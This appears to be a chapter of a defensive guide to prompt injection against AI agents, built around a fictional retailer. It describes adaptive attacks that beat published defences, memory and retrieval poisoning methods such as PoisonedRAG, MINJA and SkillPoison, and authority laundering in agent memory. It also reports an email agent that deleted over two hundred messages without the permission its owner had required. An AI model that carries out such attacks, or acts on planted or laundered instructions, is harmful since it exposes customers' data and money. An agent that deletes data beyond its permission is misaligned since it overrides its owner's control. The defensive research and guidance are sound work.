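Many detectors are small language models trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. They are cheap and easy to add because the main model stays the same. But a politely worded lie about company policy looks much like a real policy, and Nasr and colleagues found that detectors could not catch such texts without also blocking many more harmless ones. When a detector wrongly blocks a message at Brindle, a customer with a broken lamp gets no answer.

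Some detectors rely on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If the second model fails to repeat it, the text probably interfered and may contain an injection. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If the same tool call appears in both runs, it probably came from the outside text rather than the user's request.

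Anthropic combines two checks in its own products. Probes examine tool results before the model acts on them, and in auto mode a classifier also blocks potentially dangerous actions. An attack has to get past both to succeed. Anthropic describes the checks as independent, but the same wording could defeat both if it makes a harmful action look like part of the user's task.

### Twelve defences against attackers who could adapt

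Developers usually test a defence against a fixed set of old attacks, but real attackers can look at the defence and try something else. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks to test ten defences against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks.

Each attack repeated the same cycle. It proposed some text, scored how well the text worked, kept the best candidates and used them to write better ones. The team did this in four ways:

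- Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to the text would help. The team found them unreliable and used them on only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it when its text comes closer to success.
- Search attacks ask a language model to write variations on earlier attempts, then keep a varied pool of the most promising ones.
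- Human attackers write the text themselves. More than 500 people entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges.

Most of the defences had near-zero success rates for attackers in their original tests. On the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for agents, the attack success rate was as low as 1% against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign. The adaptive attacks gave very different results:

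| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack | Attack success rate, as a share of test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Changes the prompt | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Changes the prompt | Search | Over 95% |
| RPO (jailbreaks) | Adds text that a program has optimised to prevent harmful answers | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| | | Gradient | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | Trains the model | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
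| StruQ | Trains the model | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect attacks | Search | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Detects attacks | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Uses a secret test | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Uses a secret test | Search | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

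The human attackers, as a group, beat every challenge they faced, while the search attack succeeded on 69% of the tasks selected for comparing the two. The adaptive attacks still got through when the team combined several detectors.

In these tests, attackers could make many attempts at each task and received far more feedback than a stranger usually would, so spotlighting's 95% is not the share of hostile emails that would get past it. The search attack used each detector's confidence score, and the human competitors could watch the agent reason. The team tested whether the defences could withstand a determined attacker with plenty of computing power, and deliberately did not measure how much effort a break requires. The rates also come from different tests, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't make it the best of the 12.

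The study is still strong evidence against trusting a supplier's near-zero figure from a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, and Brindle might well buy one for that purpose.

### What the system cards report

A system card is a developer's description of a new model and the tests it has been through. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, has unusually detailed figures on indirect prompt injection. The tests come from Anthropic and from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in attacking models and has an automated attacker called Shade.

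| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts | Without injection safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark: 37 scenarios, 1,804 attacks from competitions | 1, 10 or 15 | Chance of at least one success: 0.1%, 0.7% or 1.0% | Not part of the test |
| Coding, earlier Shade | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% of attempts; 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts; 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% of attempts; 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts; 36 scenarios |
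| Operating a computer through its screen, Shade | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts; 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts; 2 scenarios |
| Browsing, attacks by professional testers | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% of attempts; 10 scenarios | No successes |

The scenario counts include every scenario in which at least one attempt worked. The safeguards are Anthropic's probes, plus auto mode in the browsing test. The rows aren't directly comparable because the attackers, tasks and numbers of attempts differ.

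How often injections succeed depends heavily on the attacker. Without injection safeguards, the earlier version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts on 40 coding scenarios against Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning, while the stronger version succeeded in 90.93%. With the safeguards, the stronger version succeeded in 18.21%. Gray Swan had trained it for longer and on a wider range of attacks. Gray Swan also trained both versions on the test scenarios, whereas real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact application they target. Anthropic therefore regards the figures as a stress test rather than a forecast.

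Opus 5 drew some enthusiastic coverage when it was released in July. Anthropic's Boris Cherny called it "our least prompt injectable model yet", in a post quoted by Willison (2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* pointed to a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. In the September browsing test, attacks worked against Opus 5 in 7 of 110 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode. That is a good result, but the testers reused attacks they had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The test therefore provides little evidence of how Opus 5 would hold up against an attacker who keeps adjusting the text until it works on Opus 5.

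Gray Swan also ran its benchmark on other companies' models. After 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest of them, and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest. This comparison is fairer than one between different tests, but Anthropic published the results, and the other companies' public services may have had extra safeguards. Scores can also change when Gray Swan updates the benchmark. In July The Decoder reported 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts, and in September Anthropic reported 4.8%, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

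Fable 5.1's results suggest that adding a safeguard can sometimes make a system easier to attack. When a request triggers a separate safeguard against hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the test with the stronger Shade, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests, including every one that led to a successful attack. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself did, though these may have been easier, since they had not triggered the hacking safeguard. Still, a company that chooses a model for its resistance should ask whether a different model will sometimes answer.

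A newer or more expensive model isn't always more resistant to prompt injection. Without safeguards, only 0.28% of injection attempts during browsing succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, which was released before Fable 5.1. Cheaper models are improving too. Pogorelec (2026) reports progress in Claude Haiku 5.5 in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*. This matters to a company like Brindle, which might use a budget model for a busy inbox.

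Anthropic has since released stronger models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November. The figures in the table are therefore one version old, and Brindle should look up the results for the exact model it rents.

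### Criminal interest

Most of the attacks on agents described so far were demonstrations by researchers. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents this way. Evidence that criminals are developing tools is weaker than evidence that they are using them, and it doesn't show how many attacks succeed. But together with the theft at Cline, the report makes it hard to argue that only researchers are interested in injection.

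Tools also matter because they let unskilled people produce skilled attacks. An office worker who would never think of a false prerequisite can buy a program that writes a hundred of them. Tests against an amateur's first attempt may soon be a poor guide to the attacks that arrive in a support inbox.

### When a small success rate is too high

Training and detection can probably make successful attacks rare. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Fable 5.1 resisted about 999 in 1,000 single attempts even without injection safeguards. Anthropic argues that outsiders usually don't know how an application works and that repeated attempts raise the risk of detection. Many attackers will also move on to an easier target.

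But someone with a free email account can try again, and small risks add up over attempts as they do over writers' accounts. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who sends Brindle 500 hostile tickets has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

This calculation tends to overestimate the risk, because on some tasks every attempt fails, while on others one succeeds quickly. VentureBeat reported figures from February 2026 for a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, but the actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. With safeguards, it was 57.1%.

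An attacker who learns from each reply could do better than the calculation suggests. Brindle can make this harder by limiting how many tickets one sender can submit in a day and by not explaining in its replies why the assistant refused a request. An attacker can use many addresses, so this only delays the attack. Staff should look at a sudden run of similar tickets even if the assistant has refused them all.

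Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how much a successful attack costs. At a 0.1% success rate, 500 hostile tickets produce an average of 0.5 successful attacks. The refund tool's code now limits refunds to £40, so if each success yields one refund of that amount, the expected loss is £20. Brindle probably loses more than that to customers who lie about broken lamps. If the tool could still pay out £4,000, the expected loss would be £2,000.

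A refund limit does not protect customers' data. Brindle's assistant can look up any order and email anyone, so one ticket containing a successful injection might expose many customers' addresses. Brindle could not undo the exposure, so even a success rate of one in a thousand is too high.

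## Controlling what enters document stores and memory

An attacker who sends a hostile ticket normally gets one chance, in the conversation it starts. If the assistant saves part of the ticket, or an employee copies it into a help article, the text reappears in later conversations without the attacker sending anything more. Suppose a planted sentence has a 0.1% chance of working each time the model reads it. If 30 conversations a day use the article containing it, and staff notice after ten days, the model will have read it 300 times. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%.

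### How a passage reaches the prompt

Brindle's help articles reach the model through retrieval-augmented generation, which works like this:

1. A program splits each article into passages of a few paragraphs.
2. A small model called an encoder turns each passage into a list of numbers, its embedding. Passages on similar subjects get similar numbers, which the program keeps in an index.
3. When a customer asks a question, an encoder turns that into numbers too, and the program compares them with those of every passage.
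4. The program copies the few highest-scoring passages into the prompt, and the model answers from them.

The score of a passage *T* for a question *Q* is sim(*f*(*Q*), *g*(*T*)), where *f* and *g* encode questions and passages as lists of numbers, and sim measures how close two lists are. The score does not depend on who wrote the passage or whether it is true. An attacker who can add a passage only has to make it resemble a question that customers will ask.

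In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) turned this into an attack. They picked target questions, chose a false answer to each, and wrote five short texts per question. Part of each text resembled the question, so the search would find it, and the rest supported the false answer. Added to a store of 2,681,468 genuine texts, these texts produced the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions in one public question set. The simulated attacker could not read the store or query the model. A follow-up, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), limited the attacker to one text per question, and its attack still outperformed earlier ones.

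A large store therefore offers little protection. If an application retrieves five passages, five planted texts can fill every place, however many genuine texts the store holds. At Brindle, an attacker might target the question of what bulb wattage a certain lamp can take. A false wattage contains no instruction for an injection filter to detect, but a customer who relies on it could start a fire.

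The attacker has to predict the question and get the texts into the store. Zou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could edit Wikipedia, put up websites that the application will index, or be an insider. Brindle's store accepts only articles that one of its five editors has approved, so an outsider would have to fool an editor or steal an editor's account.

### How memory carries text into later conversations

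With memory, the application also writes to its own store. After each conversation, Brindle's model summarises what seems worth keeping and a program saves the summary as notes. Before the next conversation with that customer, the program searches the notes and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks through memory, describes this cycle with a formula that amounts to:

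memory after session *t* = *U*(memory after session *t* − 1, record of session *t*)

*U* stands for all the extracting, merging and rewriting that a memory system does. Old memory is an input to new memory, so a false note can influence later notes. The record of a session includes tool results, and the attacker in *MemoryDojo* works only through those, leaving the system prompt, the users' requests and the memory software untouched. At Brindle, a depot worker's delivery note could get into memory through a tool result.

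Earlier attackers needed more access. In *AgentPoison* (2024), the attacker needs direct write access to an agent's memory or document store. The attacker adds entries there and uses an optimisation program to find a trigger phrase. Any question containing the phrase gets an embedding close to those of the planted entries, so the search returns them. Somebody has to use the phrase for the attack to work. The attack required no model training and worked on three agents.

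*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that removes both requirements. It uses only ordinary queries to an agent whose users share one memory. The agent stores past questions with the reasoning that answered them, and uses the most similar ones as examples for new questions. An attacker asks about one patient and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look up another. Over several queries, the attacker shortens the explanation until the stored questions look normal but the stored reasoning still swaps the patients. When someone later asks about the first patient, the agent may follow these examples and fetch the second patient's prescription.

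Across agents for shopping, medical records and general questions, 98.2% of attempts to plant a record succeeded. On average, the attack succeeded on 76.8% of the victims' queries. The agents ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. But when Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) reran the attack in *SAFE-Mem* on a medical agent using GPT-4o-mini, it still redirected two-thirds of the victim's questions.

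Brindle's separate notes for each customer limit this kind of attack, but that would change if Brindle let the assistant save general lessons from its tickets.

### How a summary loses its source

A model that summarises a conversation may keep a claim but omit who made it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page containing an instruction for an agent to resume a certain workflow whenever it sets up a monitor. The agent saves the instruction as a "user workflow memory". In a later session, the memory looks like one of the user's own habits and no longer contains any wording that might have alerted a filter.

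When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote the notes, the agent later carried out the attacker's action in 93% of 30 invented attack cases. With a smaller Qwen2.5 model, on tasks based on AgentDojo, only 8% of the attacks led to an action, but 99% of the notes presented outside text as the user's own history or instructions. The attack success rate alone would have made this memory seem fairly safe. But the agent might have acted on many of the other notes if it had been asked a different question or had used a model more likely to follow instructions.

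Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call the loss of a claim's source "authority collapse" and test how common it is. They wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim. In one, the user makes it, while in the other it comes from a source with no right to decide the matter, such as a third party's report. They combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions, mostly adapted from widely used systems, with seven models.

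In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model stored at least one unauthorised claim as though the user had made it. The remaining combination avoided this only because it stored none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the models stored 26.0% of these claims and misattributed about two-thirds of those they stored, or 17.8% of all the unauthorised claims.

The researchers also gave agents the notes directly. When nothing showed a note's source, the agents took the forbidden action in 50.3% of the unauthorised cases and the legitimate one in 49.4% of the authorised cases, so they could not tell the two apart. Naming the source in the text of the note reduced the forbidden actions only to 40.5%. Adding a separate label that defined what the note could authorise reduced them to 2.7%.

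Those labels were correct by design, but predicted labels also worked well. In a complete system where a model identified the source of each note, the labels cut forbidden actions from 59 in 350 to none. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with the labels (140) as without them (139). They still failed most of the legitimate tasks, often because the memory had never stored the fact they needed, which labels can't fix.

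### False permissions without an attacker

In February 2026 an email agent deleted more than two hundred messages that its owner had only asked it to review. The owner had told it to ask before acting, but the agent lost that instruction when it shortened its context. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) uses the incident to introduce a study of memory errors that involve no attacker.

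In one scenario, a buyer has permission to order lunches from a caterer. The purchasing system later lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments", although nobody has widened the permission. The model updating the memory adopts the wider category, and the agent orders refreshments. In the worst condition, models created false permissions for 45.4% of unauthorised requests. Agents acted on a false permission in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers replaced the faulty memory with a correct one, an unauthorised action occurred in 1 of 390 trials.

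Much of the problem came from updating notes without going back to the original records. With structured notes, agents carried out 0.8% of unauthorised requests when the model had written the memory from the full history, and 27.7% when it had updated the memory piece by piece. Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every third piece lowered the second rate to 4.3%, but used up to three times as much input. In one test, though, the rate was 2.5% just after a rebuild and 48.1% after two more updates.

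The agents also went wrong by relying on their own logs. When the researchers fed each decision back into the history, the models created 171 permission records based only on the log, compared with 4 when the updates had neutral content. Brindle should keep its original tickets, occasionally rebuild its notes from them, and exclude the assistant's past refunds from the material it uses to learn the rules.

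### Skills an agent writes for itself

Some agents turn records of successful tasks into skills. Suppose Brindle recalls a faulty lamp and tells such an agent to refund it without asking for a photo. After 15 of these tickets, the agent might write itself a skill for refunding broken lamps without photos. The records were accurate and the refunds were correct, but the skill doesn't mention the recall, so the agent could apply it to lamps that weren't recalled.

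Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this kind of mistake in *SkillPoison*. They selected 15 successful experiences in which a certain behaviour really had helped, and attached notes crediting it with the success. They drew the experiences from different kinds of task to make the behaviour seem generally useful. In a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the resulting skill cut an agent's accuracy from 79% to 4%, and the attack success rate was 95.7%. With a different skill-learning system, the rate on the same test was 17.9%. On programming tasks it was 31% and 37%.

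The attacker in this study can choose which experiences the agent learns from and annotate them, and a customer can't normally do either. On a test of logical inference, accuracy fell from 94% to 24% with the annotations but was 96% without them. Brindle should therefore restrict who can select or comment on training examples. A reviewer who reads the 15 tickets one by one will find nothing wrong, so Brindle's usual review of new skills should also include the question of when the skill should *not* apply. Brindle can then test the skill on such a case, for example a broken lamp that is not part of the recall.

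### Separate collections and a quarantine

A single database for everything the assistant might look up is convenient, but it gives a customer's remark and an approved article the same standing. Brindle could divide it into collections with different write permissions:

| Collection | Who can add to it | Where the material can appear |
|---|---|---|
| Help articles | The release program, after an editor's approval | Any customer's conversation |
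| Customer notes | The program that saves summaries, in the current customer's folder only | That customer's conversations |
| Staff decisions | Support staff, each through a personal account | Conversations with the customer concerned |
| Quarantine | Any employee, supplier or agent | A reviewer's screen, never a prompt |

The database should enforce these permissions, because an instruction in the system prompt can't enforce them. The search program should also exclude other customers' notes before ranking results, rather than relying on the model to ignore them.

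Brindle loses very little by keeping separate memories, since one customer's notes are of no use to another, but other organisations may lose more. When Li and colleagues gave each user of the medical agent a separate memory, the MINJA attack stopped working, but the agent also lost 71.4% of the records it would have retrieved for harmless questions. Their own system, SAFE-Mem, keeps a shared memory and labels each claim with the person it applies to. It blocked every attempt to act on the wrong patient's records and removed only 2.0% of the useful records. The agent still drafted the wrong query for 72.4% of the victim's questions before the check blocked it.

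A quarantine holds new material until somebody has reviewed it. It suits a lamp maker's product sheet, or a lesson the assistant proposes adding to the help articles. The reviewer can run customers' most common questions against a test copy of the store and see which passages the new material would displace. Two passages that give different wattages for the same lamp are a warning. A quarantine doesn't suit customer notes, because nobody at Brindle has time to approve hundreds of them a day.

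### Labels the model cannot edit

Brindle can attach a provenance label to each customer note and restrict what the note can authorise. An ordinary program has to write the label, based on the channel the text arrived through. If the model wrote it, a customer could influence the label by signing an email as the support manager.

The program can also sign each note together with its label, so that someone who breaks into the database can't change either unnoticed. As with signed components, a valid signature doesn't make the content trustworthy, since the program would also sign the assistant's summary of a misleading ticket.

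Notes often combine several sources. The safe rule is that mixed content takes the trust level of its least trusted source. Xu and colleagues apply it to each claim separately:

authority(claim) ≤ the lowest authority among the sources that support it

A note might combine a purchase date from the order database with a customer's opinion about refund rules. If one label covers the whole note, Brindle can no longer rely on the date. If each claim has its own label, Brindle can still trust the date as a database record while giving the opinion only as much authority as the customer has.

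Even so, the rule can block legitimate actions. Cerruti and colleagues tried a strict version that kept a permission only if every source it cited had the right to grant it. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate ones fell from 93.1% to 53.2%, partly because the filter deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague. It also missed notes that named the right manager but misstated what the manager had allowed.

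### MemLineage, step by step

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, combine signatures with a record of what each note came from. Their system works in five steps:

1. When an agent saves an entry, the program records who wrote it and which earlier entries or documents the model had in front of it at the time. These are the entry's parents. The program then signs the whole record.
2. It adds the entry's fingerprint to a log that only grows. Deleting an entry leaves a marker in the log, so an intruder can't remove one unnoticed.
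3. It works out a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (from outside). A new entry takes the worst level among the parents that influenced it.
4. When the agent retrieves the entry, the program checks the signature and the log, then adds the trust level to the text that goes into the prompt.
5. When the model calls a sensitive tool, a gate looks up which entries support the details of the call. If one of them descends from outside text, the gate can refuse, ask a person, or substitute a value from a trusted source.

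The third step follows a formula. If *w*(*p*, *c*) is the influence of parent *p* on entry *c*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *τ* is a threshold that the operator sets, then

trust(*c*) = the highest trust(*p*) among parents with *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ*

Higher numbers mean less trust, so the riskiest parent determines the new entry's number. The simplest version sets every parent's influence to 1, so one outside document is enough to mark the new entry as less trusted.

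Ouyang and Hou compared this with signatures alone:

| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider plants an entry without a valid signature | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| A poisoned entry arrives through a channel for which the agent signs | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
| The agent summarises outside text and signs the summary | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |

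These tests were scripted, with one fixed outcome each, so they show that the mechanism works as designed but not how often the attacks would succeed against a real model. In a small trial with a live model, an agent summarised a supplier's document in one session and recalled the summary in another. Without a defence, the attack triggered an email in 5 of 20 runs. With MemLineage it triggered none, though with so few runs the true rate could be as high as 16%.

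The checks take less than a thousandth of a second, which is negligible compared with a model call, and all four harmless workflows in the tests still worked. But blocking an attack doesn't complete the user's task. In six banking tasks with a deliberately gullible agent, the attacker succeeded every time without a defence and never with MemLineage. The agent completed two of the tasks when the gate only refused, and four when the gate could substitute the correct payee or amount from a trusted bill.

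MemLineage's weak point is that by default it trusts entries with no recorded parents. It also trusts entries whose influence scores are too low. In one test, a simulated judge scored the first summary at 0.9 and each further summary at 70% of the one before. The fifth score was 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22, so with a threshold of 0.3 the warning was lost. A strict setting refuses any sensitive action that relies on an entry without parents, but it also blocks a reminder that the user dictated directly until the user confirms it.

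Xu and colleagues chose the strict approach for their system, the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall. When they removed 20% of the labels, no attack succeeded, but the success rate for legitimate actions dropped to 81%. When they forged 10% of the records of user confirmation, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The program that writes labels and confirmations therefore needs the same protection as Brindle's release program.

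A gate on tools also doesn't protect the answers that customers read, so a gate on refunds wouldn't stop Brindle's assistant from repeating a false wattage. Li and colleagues counted how often an answer endorsed or acted on a planted claim. With one model, the rate was 26.7% without a defence and 24.6% with MemLineage. Withholding everything that came from outside cut the rate to 2.7%, but the agent then recalled only 9.6% of what users had explicitly asked it to remember, down from 75.9%. With SAFE-Mem, the rate was 2.6% and the agent recalled 86.3%. SAFE-Mem lets the model report what a web page claimed, but doesn't let that claim serve as the user's preference, rule or permission. The team was testing its own system against rivals, and it scored the answers with a language model that agreed with human judges 83.5% of the time. Still, the differences are large, and the weakness the team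 found in MemLineage follows from its design.

### A false refund rule, a week later

Suppose Brindle requires a photo before it refunds a broken lamp, unless a staff member waives the requirement. The refund tool needs an order number, an amount, and either a photo or a waiver.

On Monday a customer asks about a delivery and mentions, incorrectly, that someone in support has agreed that refunds on this account never need photos. The assistant answers the delivery question and saves the note "No photo needed for this customer's refunds." The note presents the claim as a rule and omits that it came from the customer. But the program that saves the note records Monday's ticket as its parent, gives it the trust level of a customer's email, and signs it.

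The following Monday the customer reports a broken lamp and asks for £38 back. The search finds the note, the signature is valid, and the note goes into the prompt with its label. Suppose the model overlooks the label and calls the refund tool with a waiver. The gate then checks where each detail came from:

| Detail | Where it came from | Who can decide it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a refund | Today's ticket | The customer | Accepted |
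| Order number and £38 | Order database | The order database | Accepted |
| Waiver of the photo | The note, and through it last Monday's ticket | Support staff | Refused |

The gate blocks the refund, and the assistant asks for a photo. Signature checks alone would have allowed the refund, because the assistant did write the note. A filter on incoming tickets would probably have missed the problem too, since one ticket contained a polite remark and the other an ordinary request. The assistant can still use the note to tell a colleague what the customer said last week.

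If someone in support really had agreed, they could enter a waiver in the staff decisions collection, for this order only and with an expiry date, and the gate would accept it. Even if the customer repeated the claim in twenty emails, its trust level would not rise.

If the program had failed to record the link to Monday's ticket, MemLineage's default setting would have treated the note as trusted and Brindle would have paid. Brindle should use the strict setting for refunds and for changes to a customer's email address, even though staff will sometimes have to confirm a genuine instruction twice.

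## Limiting what a hijacked application can do

A £40 limit and a check on waivers protect Brindle's money, but a hostile ticket could still make the assistant look up any customer's order and email it to a stranger. Filters and better models make this rarer. Brindle can also reduce the damage when an attack succeeds by removing every power the assistant doesn't need to answer tickets.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) measures that damage by the most serious thing an agent can complete before another independent decision is needed. Brindle's assistant could currently email out the whole order database, one customer at a time, before anyone had to decide anything. Requiring staff to approve each outgoing email might prevent that. But OpenAI warns that even if someone approves what an agent sends, sensitive records it has already read might still leave by another route. Brindle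 therefore has to limit what the assistant can read as well as what it can send.

### Whose rights the agent uses

In the Australian Signals Directorate's example of a patching agent, a user outside the privileged IT group gets the agent to delete firewall logs. The agent has write access across the file system, and nothing checks whether the user has it too.

The alternative is to let the agent do only what the requester could do. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, treat this as an upper limit and say developers should reduce the agent's access as far as the task allows. The patching agent would refuse to delete logs for that user. It would also refuse to delete them when an IT administrator had asked only for a patch, because installing a patch doesn't require deleting logs.

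An application can limit an agent to the requester's permissions without giving it the requester's password. OpenAI recommends giving the agent its own identity, so that logs show which actions were the agent's, and short-lived credentials that cover one task for one person. At Brindle, a program would create such a credential whenever someone opened the chat panel. A temp's account can't issue refunds, so the assistant couldn't issue them in a temp's session either. The payment system would reject a £400 refund however the temp worded the request.

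Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that a system should check these rights at every tool call. A check at the start of a session can't account for what the agent reads later. If the support manager asks for a summary of the week's complaints, instructions in a hostile ticket can make the agent act with the manager's rights. Surapani and colleagues describe this as outside content borrowing the user's authority.

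### Dropping to the rights of whoever wrote the text

David C endorses a simple rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. When a model processes text from a party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Together with the limits above, this gives:

rights now = rights the task needs ∩ rights of the requester ∩ rights of everyone whose text the model has read

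The symbol ∩ means the model keeps only the rights that appear in every set. Once the manager's session includes a customer's ticket, the assistant can do only what that customer could do.

Brindle then has to decide what a customer can do. Suppose it would be willing to offer a website form that refunds up to £40 for a broken lamp to the original card after the customer uploads a photo. It can safely let the assistant issue the same refund under the same conditions while the model reads that customer's ticket, because an injection would get the sender nothing that the form wouldn't.

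The other tools need similar changes. The look-up tool currently accepts any order number. In the new version, the program that receives the email identifies the customer, and the tool returns only that customer's orders. The email tool no longer has an address field and replies only to the address on the account, so a malicious ticket can't make the model send the reply elsewhere. Brindle also has to verify the sender, because anyone can type someone else's address into the "from" line of an email.

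The rule is harder to follow when the model needs text from several parties. If a customer asks about a missing parcel, the tracking result may include a note by a depot worker, who isn't allowed to issue refunds. The assistant would then lose its refund tool just when the customer needs it. Brindle could avoid this by having the tracking tool return only one of four fixed words, such as "delivered" or "lost". A dishonest depot worker could still report a parcel as lost, but couldn't give the model instructions.

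The rule doesn't prevent every harm. A thief who edits the system prompt writes with Brindle's authority, so the model keeps all its tools. A help article with a false bulb wattage can mislead customers even if the model uses no tools. The rule also can't stop a customer from lying about a broken lamp.

### Meta's Rule of Two

In EchoLeak, Copilot could read private files, took in an outsider's email as input, and could send data out through an image link. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

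Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

A person or another reliable check has to approve the actions of any agent that needs all three properties. Property C covers more than sending data out, so the rule also applies to attackers who want to delete files or make payments.

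Meta's example is an assistant that manages someone's inbox. Its developer could let it read only emails from trusted senders, which removes A. Running it in a test environment without real data removes B. Requiring a person to check each draft, or allowing emails only to trusted recipients, removes C. An agent can also change configuration during a session. For example, it could do research on the open internet and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

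Brindle's original assistant has all three properties. It can't give up property A, because tickets come from strangers. With the new tools, it can read only the current customer's orders and send them only to that customer, who is entitled to them. Whether it still has property B is debatable. Under a strict reading it does, so a person would have to approve every £38 refund. Under the privilege-drop rule, the assistant could pay such a refund alone. That rule suits Brindle better because it takes account of whose data the assistant can reach. The Rule of Two is easier to apply at a first design meeting, before anyone has worked out detailed rights.

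Meta lists several problems that its rule doesn't prevent, including misinformation in an agent's answers, the agent's own mistakes and users who confirm a warning without thinking. The rule also covers only one session at a time, so text from a stranger could enter memory in one session and look trustworthy in the next, unless it is stored with a label showing where it came from.

### How CaMeL handles a request

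These rules take powers away from a model that has read outside text. CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, instead prevents outside text from reaching the model that decides what to do. Suppose Brindle's support manager types, "Email the repair quote for ticket 812 to the address the customer gives there." CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. A privileged model receives the manager's request and a list of tools, but not the ticket. It writes a short program that fetches the ticket, extracts an address, fetches the quote and emails it.
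2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the ticket and stores it with a label recording that it came from a customer.
3. The interpreter gives the ticket to a second, quarantined model and asks for an email address. This model has no tools. The address it returns inherits the ticket's label.
4. The interpreter fetches the quote, whose label allows only Brindle's staff and this customer to read it.
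5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the labels against Brindle's policy. If the address matches the one on the customer's account, the email goes out. Otherwise the interpreter refuses or asks the manager.

Suppose the ticket also contains an instruction to send the customer list to a stranger. The instruction may manipulate the quarantined model's output, but the model can't export a list, and the program has no step that does. At most, the model can return the stranger's address, and the label check then blocks the quote.

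The last step depends on the policy. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a similar task in which the recipient's address comes from an untrusted email. The policy requires a trusted subject and message but accepts an untrusted address, so the email is sent. This policy may be fine for sending a public leaflet but not a private quote.

CaMeL stops nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo and completes a comparable share of tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). CaMeL's developers, Debenedetti and colleagues, report in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) that it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

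### What CaMeL's guarantee excludes

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control flow from data flow. Control flow is which actions run, in what order and under what conditions. Separating the two models guarantees that outside text can't change the control flow. Data flow is the information that passes through those actions, which outside text can still distort. If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to a manager, a hostile calendar entry can't add a second email but can change what the first one says. Policies can catch some of these changes, but a false sentence in a permitted email may not violate any of them.

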